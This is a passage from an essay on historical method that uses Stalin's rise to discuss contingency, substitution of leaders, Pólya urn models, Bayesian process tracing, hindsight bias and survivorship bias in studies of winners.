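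The same approach works for the accidents of the 1920s, and here Carr seems to draw his line in the wrong place. We can ask in general what tends to happen when a leading member of a committee misses months of meetings, even though Trotsky's fever teaches us nothing about when the next politician will catch one. Lenin's stroke is a better example because it left a ruler alive but unable to govern. If that has happened in other regimes, we can check whether the administrators usually gained power. An accident's effects can follow a pattern even though its timing may be a fluke. Carr makes surprisingly little use of a very similar point he quotes from Montesquieu, that when the loss of one battle ruins a state, a general cause had made the state so easy to ruin.

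The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought Carr had overstated his case for a different reason. In *Mr Carr's Big Battalions*, Berlin (1962) asks whether Stalin's death before 1924 would really have interested only biographers with no sense of history. Historians study individuals for their own sake as well as for what they exemplify. This is a fair complaint about Carr's view of history, but it doesn't support the claim that Stalin's career has no general lessons, because Berlin was defending the study of things that don't generalize without denying that other things do.

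Carr also called might-have-beens a parlour game, but he accepts that "Robinson would be alive if he hadn't gone out", which is itself a might-have-been. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, Ben-Menahem argues that historians cannot do without might-have-beens, since we need them even to understand what it means for an individual to make a difference.

### Whether the part finds another actor

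*Substitution* happens when another person fills a role in place of its actual holder. The weak claim, that the post would have been filled, is nearly always true. People argue about the stronger claim, that the replacement would have done much the same things.

Friedrich Engels gave the classic statement of the view that someone else would have taken Napoleon's place in a letter of January 1894. He wrote that it was pure chance that Napoleon became the military dictator of an exhausted French Republic, but that without him another man would have filled the role. His proof was that such a man had always appeared when he became necessary, and he mentioned Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. He added that the substitute might be good or bad. This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because a bad substitute might have lost Napoleon's early battles and never become dictator.

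The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov made a more careful case in his 1898 essay on the individual's role in history. He argued that if a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, someone else would have taken his place, and events would have gone in the same direction even if the replacement had been inferior in every way. He also tried to explain why we find this hard to believe. Once Napoleon had become the general who restored order, no other general could take that role, so we never saw what the others would have done. We then credit Napoleon personally with the power of everything that pushed him forward, which Plekhanov called an optical illusion.

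That point applies to Stalin. If he had died in 1921, some provincial organizer whom nobody remembers might have turned out to be a formidable general secretary. The lack of an obvious second Stalin is at most weak evidence that there wasn't one, and it gives us no reason to think there was.

Plekhanov conceded that another general might have been more peaceable than Napoleon. Such a general might have died in the Tuileries palace instead of on St Helena, and the Bourbon kings might never have returned to France. Plekhanov classed these differences as individual features of events, which leaders can change, as opposed to the general trend, which they can't. He may be right, but then the general trend is compatible with a great many different European histories, which makes his claim much easier to defend but also much less interesting.

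Sidney Hook, an American philosopher, objected in *The Hero in History* (1943) that Engels's argument is circular if our only evidence that a great man was necessary is that one appeared. To test the argument, we would need to identify the necessity in some other way and then count the occasions when no great man appeared. Nove's example of Poland, which never got the reform it needed, looks like one of those occasions.

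Hook called a person *eventful* if their actions changed the course of events, and *event-making* if they did so because of outstanding intelligence, will and character. The Dutch boy of legend who put his finger in the leaking dike was eventful, but almost any boy could have done the same. Hook considered Lenin event-making and thought the October Revolution would not have happened without him.

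Trotsky more or less agreed, which is surprising for a Marxist. In his *History of the Russian Revolution* he declined to say that the party would have found the right course without Lenin, because time was short and the chance might have passed. In his diary for 1935 he wrote that October would have happened without him as long as Lenin was there, but not if both had been absent, though he was not a neutral judge of his own importance. A contributor to Partisan Review (1983) likewise doubted that Trotsky, Stalin, Kamenev and Zinoviev could have made a successful revolution if a train had run Lenin over.

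Trotsky therefore believed that Lenin was irreplaceable and that the party machine had created Stalin. These beliefs may reflect favouritism, but they are compatible. Lenin's likely replacements disagreed with him about what to do in 1917. When he returned to Petrograd in April, Kamenev and Stalin were offering the Provisional Government conditional support, and in October Zinoviev and Kamenev opposed the insurrection. But if Stalin was simply giving the party's officials what they wanted, as Trotsky claimed, then Stalin's likely replacements wanted roughly what he did.

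To help decide the matter, we can list the people who could realistically have taken over on a given date and look at what they said and did before anyone knew the result. A substitute also has to arrive before the opportunity closes, so Trotsky's remark about time matters more for 1917 than for farm policy, where the regime had years. If only ruthless and driven people could reach the top of the Bolshevik party, different accidents would have produced different leaders with similar characters. Finally, we can look at what happened when comparable leaders did disappear, especially when they died by accident, which economists have tested statistically.

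The result of the first of these tests is mixed for forced collectivization. The leading Bolsheviks' dislike of markets suggests that many of them might have started it, but not that they would have continued it through a famine. Other Communist governments did stop. Yugoslavia let its peasants leave the collective farms in 1953, and Poland did the same in 1956. But both had already seen how Soviet collectivization turned out, and the Bolsheviks had no such example in 1930.

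Even Carr, who once wrote that circumstances made Stalin, later took a middle position. In *The Russian Revolution and the West*, a 1978 interview, he speculated that a healthy Lenin would have faced exactly the same problems in the 1920s and 1930s. Lenin would have wanted large mechanized farms and would not have settled for Bukharin's slow industrialization. But he had a moral authority that no other leader shared, and Carr thought he would have used far less coercion and the result "would have been nothing like what happened". On this account, Lenin would have faced the same problems as Stalin and pursued the same goals, but would not have caused as many deaths.

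It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Lenin's death has no lessons. Evans says Carr gave accident more weight in his later thinking, but the London Review of Books' *What is history?*, a review of the second edition, found that he had changed his mind about nothing. The interview at least suggests that he thought Lenin's arterial disease had made an enormous difference.

### An urn in which the winner is an accident

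The reader's argument depended on inferring "nothing general follows" from "the winner was accidental". A toy model is enough to show that this inference is invalid.

A Pólya urn is a mathematical model that starts with one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time.

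Suppose first that the chances are proportional to the numbers, so that two red balls and one black give red a chance of 2/3. Over three draws, the chance of red every time is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is 1/4. The chance of red, red and then black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders with exactly two reds are equally likely, so the chance of getting two reds in any order is also 1/4. By symmetry, the same goes for one red and for none. After *n* draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to *n* has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1). In the long run the share of red balls in the urn settles at some fixed value, and all values are equally likely. The early draws have a lasting effect, but nobody can say in advance whether the result will be lopsided.

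Now change one thing and let the chances follow the *squares* of the numbers. Two red balls and one black now give odds of 4 to 1. If red keeps winning, the odds become 9 to 1, then 16 to 1, and so on. The chance that black never comes up again after a first red draw is

4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 × …

This product converges to about 0.54 (exactly 2π/sinh π). Under the proportional rule the matching product is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × …, which shrinks to zero, so black always comes back eventually. Under the squared rule black may never come back, and if it does, it usually still loses.

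| After a first red draw | Chances follow the numbers | Chances follow the squares |
|---|---|---|
| Red comes up again next time | 67% | 80% |
| Black never comes up again | 0% | 54% |
| Red has the larger share in the long run | 75% | 88% |
| One colour eventually takes every further draw | Never | Always |

In the squared urn, the identity of the winner is an accident. The colours have no abilities, and the first draw, which is a coin toss, goes a long way towards deciding the result, so studying the winning colour wouldn't explain why it won. But in every run, with probability one, one colour eventually takes all the remaining draws. We can therefore say something general about how this kind of contest ends, even though the winner is an accident. The same result holds if the numbers are raised to any power greater than one.

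The party's supposed circular flow of power would resemble the squared urn if a leader with somewhat more appointments gained many more votes, and if those votes brought him still more appointments. The ban on factions might have had that effect by strengthening whoever had the majority. The model can't settle whether the party really worked this way, because choosing the squared rule already assumes that power compounds. That is a question for historians, and Harris's doubts about the bargain between Stalin and the secretaries count against the resemblance.

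The urn model also leaves out much more. Its balls are identical, whereas Kotkin thinks a weaker man in Stalin's post would have lost it. The balls can't combine against the leading colour, as Stalin's rivals belatedly did against him. The urn's rule is fixed from outside, while politicians can change the rules partway through, as the Bolsheviks did in 1921. The model also has no equivalent of death, so it can't represent the return of collective leadership after Stalin died.

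## How much one case can support a general claim

In the urn example, we knew the rule and worked out what would happen. Historians have to infer the rule from what happened, and it usually happened only once. How much they can infer from one case depends heavily on what kind of rule they are looking for.

### What Stalin can prove and refute

One case can prove a general claim about what is possible. Stalin's rise, for example, proves that a man whom the public hardly knows can take control of a great power. According to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, Anatoly Lunacharsky left Stalin out of the ten portraits in his widely read *Revolutionary Silhouettes* of 1923, and Andrei Bubnov wrote a long essay on the party's history up to Lenin's death without mentioning him, even though Stalin was general secretary at the time.

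Stalin's rise refutes any claim that such a thing never happens, such as the claim that only famous orators take over revolutionary movements. This is true even if he won by a fluke, because a fluke still shows that it can happen. But the refutation can fail if the case is described wrongly. For example, Stalin's case shows that a leader can survive the party founder's written demand for his removal only if Lenin dictated the notes, which Kotkin doubts.

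One case can refute a claim that something always happens, but it can't prove one. Stalin's victory is consistent with the claim that whoever controls appointments always wins, as any other general secretary's victory would be. Nikita Khrushchev later held much the same post, and his colleagues removed him in 1964, which refutes the claim that the post always protects its holder.

Most of the claims people care about are weaker than "always" and stronger than "possible".

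| Form of claim | Example | What Stalin's case can do |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | An obscure official can become dictator | Prove it |
| It never happens | No obscure official becomes dictator | Refute it |
| It always happens | Whoever controls appointments wins | Agree with it, without proving it |
| It usually happens | Whoever controls appointments usually wins | Support it a little |
| One thing makes another likelier | Control of appointments improves a contender's chances | Support it a little, or a lot if the records show how it worked |

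We can't tell from Stalin's rise whether one in ten obscure officials who try to gain power as he did succeed, or one in ten thousand. For claims about frequency, we need some way to quantify the small amount of support a single case gives.

### Putting numbers on one victory

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 50 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 80 per cent is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

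odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman insist in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017) that the other hypothesis must be definite. "Appointments were not decisive" covers so many different stories that nobody could say how probable Stalin's victory would be if it were true.

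Here is an example with invented numbers. Five contenders struggle for a succession, and one of them controls appointments. On one hypothesis that control is decisive, and its holder wins 80 per cent of the time. On the other it makes no difference, and each contender has a 20 per cent chance. The holder wins. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so someone who started at 50 per cent should now be at 80 per cent. (Someone who started at 10 per cent would only get to 31.)

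Suppose instead that accidents matter much more, so that control of appointments helps but its holder still wins only 35 per cent of the time. The same victory now has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and moves a belief of 50 per cent to 64. Contingency brings the two probabilities closer together, which makes the case weaker evidence. The victory would be no evidence at all only if the holder had the same chance of winning under both hypotheses. The reader who commented on Patel's post pointed out that other people could have won, but would need to show that these chances were the same.

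Weak cases can also add up. Suppose we find twenty independent struggles like this one, and the holder of appointments wins eight of them. Each win multiplies the odds by 1.75, and each loss multiplies them by 65/80, which is about 0.81:

1.75⁸ × 0.8125¹² ≈ 7.3

That raises a belief from 50 per cent to 88 per cent. The table compares each version of the claim with the hypothesis that appointments make no difference, starting from 50 per cent in each comparison.

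| Evidence | Holder has an 80% chance | Holder has a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One win | Ratio 4, belief 80% | Ratio 1.75, belief 64% |
| Eight wins in twenty | Ratio 1/256, belief 0.4% | Ratio 7.3, belief 88% |

A single win supports the bold claim more than the weaker ones, but the twenty struggles almost rule it out, because if controlling appointments gave someone an 80 per cent chance of winning, those who had that control should have won about sixteen of them. So someone who concludes from Stalin's case alone that "control of appointments decides successions" may be choosing the version of the claim that more cases would refute.

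The more contingent the outcome, though, the more cases it takes to support a general claim. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive when its likelihood ratio is about 1,000. If the holder's chance of winning is 80 per cent, eight or nine struggles would typically be enough to reach that ratio. If it is 35 per cent, it would take about 110, and there may not be that many comparable successions.

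The multiplication also assumes that the struggles are independent. Communist parties in other countries copied the post of general secretary, and their ambitious members could study what Stalin had done with it, so twenty Communist successions would be weaker evidence than twenty independent struggles. The ratio also depends on counting the losses. If historians left out the twelve losses, it would be 88 instead of 7.3.

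The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival hypothesis. Kotkin thinks Stalin was far abler than Trotsky. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the ablest contender wins 80 per cent of the time, and that Stalin was the ablest. His victory is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Stalin had the post and, if Kotkin is right, the ability as well, so we can't tell from his victory alone which one explains it.

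### Lieberson's objection

In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson turned this sort of difficulty into a general objection to studies that compare two or three cases and look for the factor that differs between them. He argued that such a comparison works only if the cause always produces its effect, there is only one cause, causes don't combine, and no case is misdescribed. His example, like Carr's, involves a drunk driver. Two drivers are drunk, but only one of them meets a car coming from the right and crashes. Someone who looks for the difference between them will conclude that the other car caused the crash and drinking did not, since both drivers had been drinking.

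Stalin's victory over Trotsky in the Soviet succession doesn't by itself show that running the secretariat decided the outcome. Stalin ran it and Trotsky didn't, but they also differed in their health, in how long they had been Bolsheviks (Trotsky joined only in 1917), and in how willing they were to make alliances. Comparing them also can't reveal the effect of the ban on factions, because both lived under it. And if Stalin's post was valuable mainly because Lenin fell ill and organized opposition was illegal, the question of what the post did by itself may not have a good answer.

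With only one or two cases, there are far more possible causes than cases, and Lieberson seems right that comparing outcomes won't separate them. But a police officer investigating a drunk driver's crash would look at the skid marks to see how late the driver braked, rather than compare outcomes.

### Looking inside the case

Social scientists call this process tracing. The political scientist David Collier defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of a researcher's questions and hypotheses. In *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011), he remarks that comparisons of a few matched cases urgently need help from process tracing. The method addresses Lieberson's objection by treating a case as a source of many observations.

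Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, distinguished four ways that evidence can test a hypothesis. They differ in whether failing the test rules out the hypothesis and whether passing establishes it. One example of a hypothesis to test is that Stalin won because provincial secretaries owed him their jobs and voted for him in return.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that fits the hypothesis but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Stalin's obscurity is an example. If he rose through patronage, we would expect few people outside the party offices to know him. But we would expect much the same if the secretaries backed the whole leadership for their own reasons.

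A hypothesis has to pass a *hoop test* to survive, though passing doesn't prove much. If Stalin exchanged jobs for loyalty, his secretariat must have had some idea whom it was appointing. Harris found that it mostly had none, so the hypothesis nearly fails the test. It survives because the officials may have filled thousands of minor posts without knowing the candidates but carefully chosen the provincial secretaries, whose votes mattered.

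A *smoking gun* is enough to establish a hypothesis, but its absence doesn't refute the hypothesis. One example would be a letter in which Stalin promised a secretary his job in return for his delegation's votes. The shortage of such evidence in the archives counts only somewhat against the patronage hypothesis, because officials rarely file such bargains.

A *doubly decisive* test establishes one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes, warns that the evidence for such a test is rarely available. It is easier to find for narrow questions, such as whether illness kept Trotsky from bargaining with his colleagues in late 1923. The talks at his flat, and his attacks in *Pravda* soon afterwards, show that it didn't. For the patronage story, such evidence might be voting records showing that provinces with secretaries sent from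 Moscow backed Stalin, while similar provinces that had chosen their own secretaries did not.

Collier warns against taking these distinctions rigidly, and Fairfield and Charman would drop them, because evidence favours one hypothesis over another by degrees. They point out that one published illustration of a smoking gun has a likelihood ratio of only 4, the same as the single victory in the invented example. They prefer to measure evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, 100 is 20 decibels, and 1,000 is 30 decibels, about the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation.

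Their own example comes from Chile, where the right-wing opposition agreed in 2005 to abolish a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that the right agreed because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. Rival explanations were that Chile's party institutions encourage consensus, or that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much money at stake. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but had given up each time because the right resisted. The pair score this testimony at 30 decibels for Fairfield's explanation over the one about institutions, because the institutions hadn't changed. They score it at only 3 decibels, a ratio of 2, over the explanation about money, because the sums at stake could well have shrunk by 2005.

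The same approach lets us combine the fact that Stalin won with evidence about how he won. If the bold hypothesis is true, and control of appointments gives its holder an 80 per cent chance of winning, the archives should also contain traces of appointees repaying their patron. To invent numbers again, the chance of finding plenty of such traces might be 70 per cent if appointments are decisive and 10 per cent if they make no difference.

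| What we find | If appointments are decisive | If they make no difference | Ratio | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin wins, plenty of traces | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 28 | 97% |
| Stalin wins, few traces | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.3 | 57% |

Harris's findings match the bottom row. Stalin's victory raised our belief from 50 per cent to 80, and the scarcity of traces in the archives lowers it most of the way back. Plentiful traces would have multiplied the odds by 7, nearly as much as all twenty struggles did in the example where accidents mattered. A single case can therefore be substantial evidence, provided somebody has examined it in detail.

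Fairfield and Charman add two rules that matter a lot for Stalin. When evidence comes from a person, we should ask how probable it is that this person would *say* such a thing under each hypothesis. Trotsky might well have credited Stalin's rise to the party machine if that was true, but he had every reason to say so even if it was false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. We should also ask how surprising each new piece of evidence is given what we already have. If ten historians took their account of the succession from Trotsky, all eleven accounts count as one witness.

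The obvious weakness of Bayesian analysis is that somebody has to make up the numbers. Fairfield and Charman know of no clear procedure for turning archives and interviews into probabilities, and they warn that figures can hide vagueness behind false precision. The method is also slow. Their analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than the article in which Fairfield had covered that case and three others. They also need hypotheses that exclude one another, but Stalin's post, his skill and the secretaries' interests may all have contributed. Andrew Bennett, who helped develop process tracing, is more enthusiastic. In *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022), he quotes a colleague's remark that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements that scholars had to make anyway.

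Estimating these probabilities seems most useful because it helps the two sides in the dispute over the secretariat find where they disagree. Someone who thinks that conspirators almost never leave records might put the chance of plentiful traces at 15 per cent even if appointments were decisive. The thin archives then hardly matter, and that person's belief that appointments were decisive stays at 79 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree about how Bolsheviks kept files, which they can investigate.

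Lieberson's objection still partly holds. Good archives might show that appointments won Stalin the votes, but not that they would do so in a party that tolerated factions or had a healthy founder. The calculation avoided this problem because it rested on the assumption that the holder's chance is the same in every succession, which can't be defended without knowing about other successions.

### Knowing how it ended

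All these calculations require an estimate of how likely Stalin was to win, and anyone making that estimate already knows that he did. Siegelbaum notes that Stalin's succession seems obvious in retrospect.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran three experiments to measure how knowing an event's outcome affects people's estimates of how probable it was. He published them in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of unfamiliar events. One was the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in mountains that suited them. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, either a British victory, a Gurkha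 victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, based on the description.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of winning, on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2 per cent. Students who read a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among students who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and in every one the students who read that an outcome had happened rated it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He calculated that the report shifted students' estimates as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 would.

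The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group, students who didn't know the outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 out of 7, and those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.8.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The instruction made little difference, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of others who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

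Fischhoff acknowledges that some of the shift may be reasonable, because an outcome can teach us something about the forces involved. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants in 2021, while Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original had low replicability. It would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the effect.

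Still, we can apply an effect of that size to the example of the five contenders. Suppose a historian would have given the holder of appointments a 35 per cent chance before the struggle, but hindsight doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 52 per cent. Hindsight is less likely to distort the 20 per cent for pure chance, because that figure comes from counting the contenders. The likelihood ratio then rises from 1.75 to 2.6, and the belief from 64 to 72 per cent, without any new evidence. If hindsight doubled the odds under both hypotheses, the ratio would fall slightly, to about 1.6, so the danger comes mainly from inflating the odds under the explanation one already favours.

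Hindsight can also make ordinary facts look like decisive evidence. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History observes that Stalin's appointment was routine bureaucratic news in 1922 and only later looked like the origin of his supremacy. The notice in *Pravda* named three secretaries, Stalin, Vyacheslav Molotov and Valerian Kuibyshev, and probably few readers guessed that one of them would rule the country.

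Reading what people wrote before they knew the result works better than trying to forget the result. Lunacharsky's ten portraits suggest that Stalin's victory was not at all obvious in 1923. But notes attributed to Lenin contain a warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power as general secretary. Whether or not Lenin dictated that warning, whoever wrote it had noticed how much power the post carried years before Stalin won.

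## What can be learned by looking only at those who reached the top

People who know how a contest ended tend to study only the winner. Many books cover Stalin, but very little has been written about the provincial organizers who wanted power as badly as he did and failed to get it. Patel also started from winners when he observed that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. His observation doesn't show that intelligence matters little for power, because it leaves out the people who sought power and failed.

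### Why the most powerful person is rarely the most intelligent

Tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but the tallest father in a country almost never has the tallest son. The correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is roughly 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. A man becomes the tallest in the country only if nearly everything that affects height made him taller, and his son shares only some of those influences.

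Power probably works similarly. If it depends on charisma, ambition, connections and luck as well as intelligence, the most powerful person needs an extraordinary total across all five. Only a handful of people are supremely intelligent, and one of them is very unlikely to also have extraordinary amounts of everything else. Far more people are merely very intelligent, so the highest total probably belongs to one of them.

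To put numbers on this, assume that power and intelligence both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they do so jointly. The unit is the standard deviation. About 16 per cent of people are more than one deviation above the mean, and about 2 per cent are more than two above it. The most powerful of 100 million people then stands about 5.6 deviations above the mean in power, and we can estimate that person's intelligence:

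expected intelligence = correlation × power

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 2.8 standard deviations, or an IQ of 142 on the usual scale. About 256,000 people would be more intelligent than that.

| Correlation between power and intelligence | Expected intelligence of the most powerful person | People above that level | Chance that this person also reaches 5.6 deviations in intelligence |
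|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 million | 1 in 93 million |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 13 million | 1 in 410,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 256,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 4,400 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 23 | 1 in 10 |

Even if the correlation between intelligence and power were 0.9, the most powerful person probably wouldn't be the most intelligent. The fact that a ruler isn't the cleverest person alive is therefore almost no evidence about whether intelligence helps. That observation is more than 99.9 per cent likely if the correlation is 0.5 and practically certain if it is zero, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The observation still counts against the definition Patel was testing.

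A measurement would be more useful. Suppose someone had tested the most powerful person and found an intelligence 2 deviations above the mean, an IQ of 130. That result is about 5.6 times likelier if the correlation is 0.5 than if it is zero, so it would raise a belief in the correlation from 50 per cent to 85. (This 5.6 is unrelated to the earlier one.) The score is well below the 2.8 expected with a correlation of 0.5, but it still favours the correlation because a person picked without regard to intelligence would very rarely score as high as 2. A score below about 1.5 deviations, or an IQ of 122, would be evidence for no correlation, even if it were higher than that of nine people in ten.

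A score of 2 is almost as likely under a correlation of 0.2 as under 0.5, so one ruler's test result could suggest that intelligence matters, but we could learn little from it about how much. Nobody has such a result for Stalin. Historians have his writings, his decisions and other people's descriptions of his memory, but anyone who turns those into a score already knows that he reached the top, which could bias the score.

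The assumption that performance is normally distributed is also open to doubt. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and argued that individual performance is highly skewed. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, replied that the performance measures used may have caused the extreme departures from normality. For example, we shouldn't expect a bell curve if a measure counts only people who have already succeeded.

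We can easily correct for skewness by ranking people by power and giving each rank the score it would have on a bell curve. A harder problem is that the relationship between the two traits may change near the top. Suppose intelligence helped people up to one standard deviation above the mean and made no difference beyond that. The overall correlation could still be 0.5, but the most powerful person's expected intelligence would be much less than 2 standard deviations above the mean. Something like this may happen with money. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol reported in 2023 that the highest-earning Swedish men had slightly lower average cognitive ability than men who earned somewhat less. The figure of 256,000 therefore depends on the bell-curve assumption, and the real number of people cleverer than the most powerful person could be much larger or smaller.

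### Winners are usually lucky as well

The economist Robert Frank made a similar point about luck in his book *Success and Luck*. Financial Advisor's *Why Luck Plays a Big Role in Making You Rich* describes a simulation in which each contestant gets random scores for skill and luck, with skill counting for 98 per cent of the result and luck for 2 per cent. With 1,000 contestants, the most skilled person wins only 22 per cent of the time, and with 100,000 only 6 per cent.

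Suppose skill counts for 98% of a contestant's total and luck for 2%. The most skilled contestant, with 99 for skill and an ordinary 50 for luck, scores 98.02. A rival with 98.5 for skill and 95 for luck scores 98.43 and wins. A small contest may have no such rival, but a large one almost always has somebody who is nearly as skilled and much luckier.

The losers in that contest are almost as skilled as the winner, but the winner is still very skilled. The statistics magazine Significance reports a similar exercise in which 450 of 100,000 imaginary doctoral students become professors and luck has a weight of 5 per cent. The professors average 92 out of 100 for merit, compared with 75 for all the students. Their average score for luck, 69, is also above the average for all the students. Prospect's *Are you successful—or just lucky?*, a critical review of Frank's book, notes that he concedes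 that almost everyone who reaches the top is highly capable, though not necessarily more so than many who missed out. On this view, Stalin's success would be good evidence that he was able, but would do little to show that he was more able than Trotsky.

Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the very best performers may have lower expected ability than those just below them. In one of their simulated games, described by the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players played 50 rounds, and success in one round made success in the next more likely.

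A smaller invented example shows how this can happen. Take 2,000 able people who succeed 90 per cent of the time and 2,000 ordinary people who succeed half the time. Half of each group play ten independent rounds. For the other half, the result of the first round repeats in the remaining nine.

| | Ten successes out of ten | Nine out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Able, separate rounds | 349 | 387 |
| Ordinary, separate rounds | 1 | 10 |
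| Able, snowballing | 900 | 0 |
| Ordinary, snowballing | 500 | 0 |
| Share who are able | 71% | over 97% |

A perfect record is a worse sign of ability here than nine successes out of ten, because an ordinary person can get a perfect record by winning a single coin toss. Nine successes out of ten can only come from separate rounds, where ordinary people almost never do that well. Similarly, about one in six of the people with no successes would be able people who failed in their opening round.

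The result holds only if the observer doesn't know which kind of contest a person was in and snowballing is fairly common among those at the very top. Liu overstates it somewhat in Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* when he says the most successful "are probably the luckiest". They may well be the luckiest, but in the invented example 71 per cent of them were also able, compared with half of the people who started.

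Power could plausibly snowball in Soviet politics. If the party's circular flow of power was real, Stalin's enormous power in the 1930s adds little to the evidence of his ability from his early victories. In that case, it makes more sense to judge his skill by how he did from 1922 to 1925, when he could still easily have lost, than by how much power he ended up with.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in a simple model that the average skill of survivors may rise over the first rounds of selection and then fall. We therefore can't assume that a politician who outlasted many rounds of expulsions was exceptionally skilled.

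Early luck may persist even when the people making promotions are sensible. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) consider an organization that wants to pick the abler of two people but has only rough measures of their performance. They find that the best selection process favours whoever did well early on, even when chance affects performance far more than differences in ability do. Early luck then usually matters more than late luck. Lenin gave Stalin increasingly important jobs because Stalin had done the previous ones well. That policy could have been reasonable and still have turned a few lucky assignments into a permanent lead.

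We should be similarly careful about leaders with a reputation for foresight. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that someone who correctly predicts an extreme success may be a poor forecaster. Someone who predicted in January 1917 that the Bolsheviks would rule Russia within the year might have been a brilliant analyst, or might have predicted revolution every year since 1905.

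### The people who lost

All these arguments concern how much credit a winner deserves. A separate problem is *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases because they succeeded and so leaving out the failures needed for comparison. Studies of the Spanish conquistadors often have this problem, since the expeditions everybody remembers are the ones that worked.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), showed how studying only successes can mislead. Scholars trying to explain fast growth in developing countries usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps a country grow. They assumed, without checking, that slow-growing countries repressed labour less.

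Geddes tested whether developing countries that repressed labour grew faster. She scored them from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or completely controlled unions, or used extreme violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the whole sample they accounted for only 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, so the pattern that had convinced people didn't hold in the whole sample. She warned that such a simple test couldn't prove that repression had no effect.

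If nearly all the contenders Stalin defeated were as ruthless as he was, ruthlessness doesn't explain why he won, though it may have been required to compete in Bolshevik politics. Trotsky had soldiers shot for desertion, and Zinoviev ran Petrograd during the Red Terror. Someone who looked only at Stalin, Hitler and Mao, who were all ruthless, could easily make the same mistake and conclude that ruthlessness brings power.

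Geddes also pointed out the opposite error, in which someone who studies only winners can miss a cause that matters because all the winners have plenty of it. If everyone in the Politburo was highly intelligent, the differences among them were small, and Stalin could beat cleverer men even if intelligence had helped all of them a great deal in getting there.

The way leaders were selected could also distort comparisons among them. Trotsky, a latecomer, was near the top within months of joining, which he could hardly have managed without exceptional talent. A Bolshevik of twenty years' standing could get there with less. So within the leadership, longer-serving members might seem less talented even if talent and length of service were unrelated in the party as a whole, an effect statisticians call collider bias. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that it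 can affect even studies that include every existing country, since the countries that disappeared are missing. Geddes points out that if every sixteenth-century state that failed to adopt some military innovation was conquered, nobody could discover the innovation's importance by studying eighteenth-century states, because all of them would have it.

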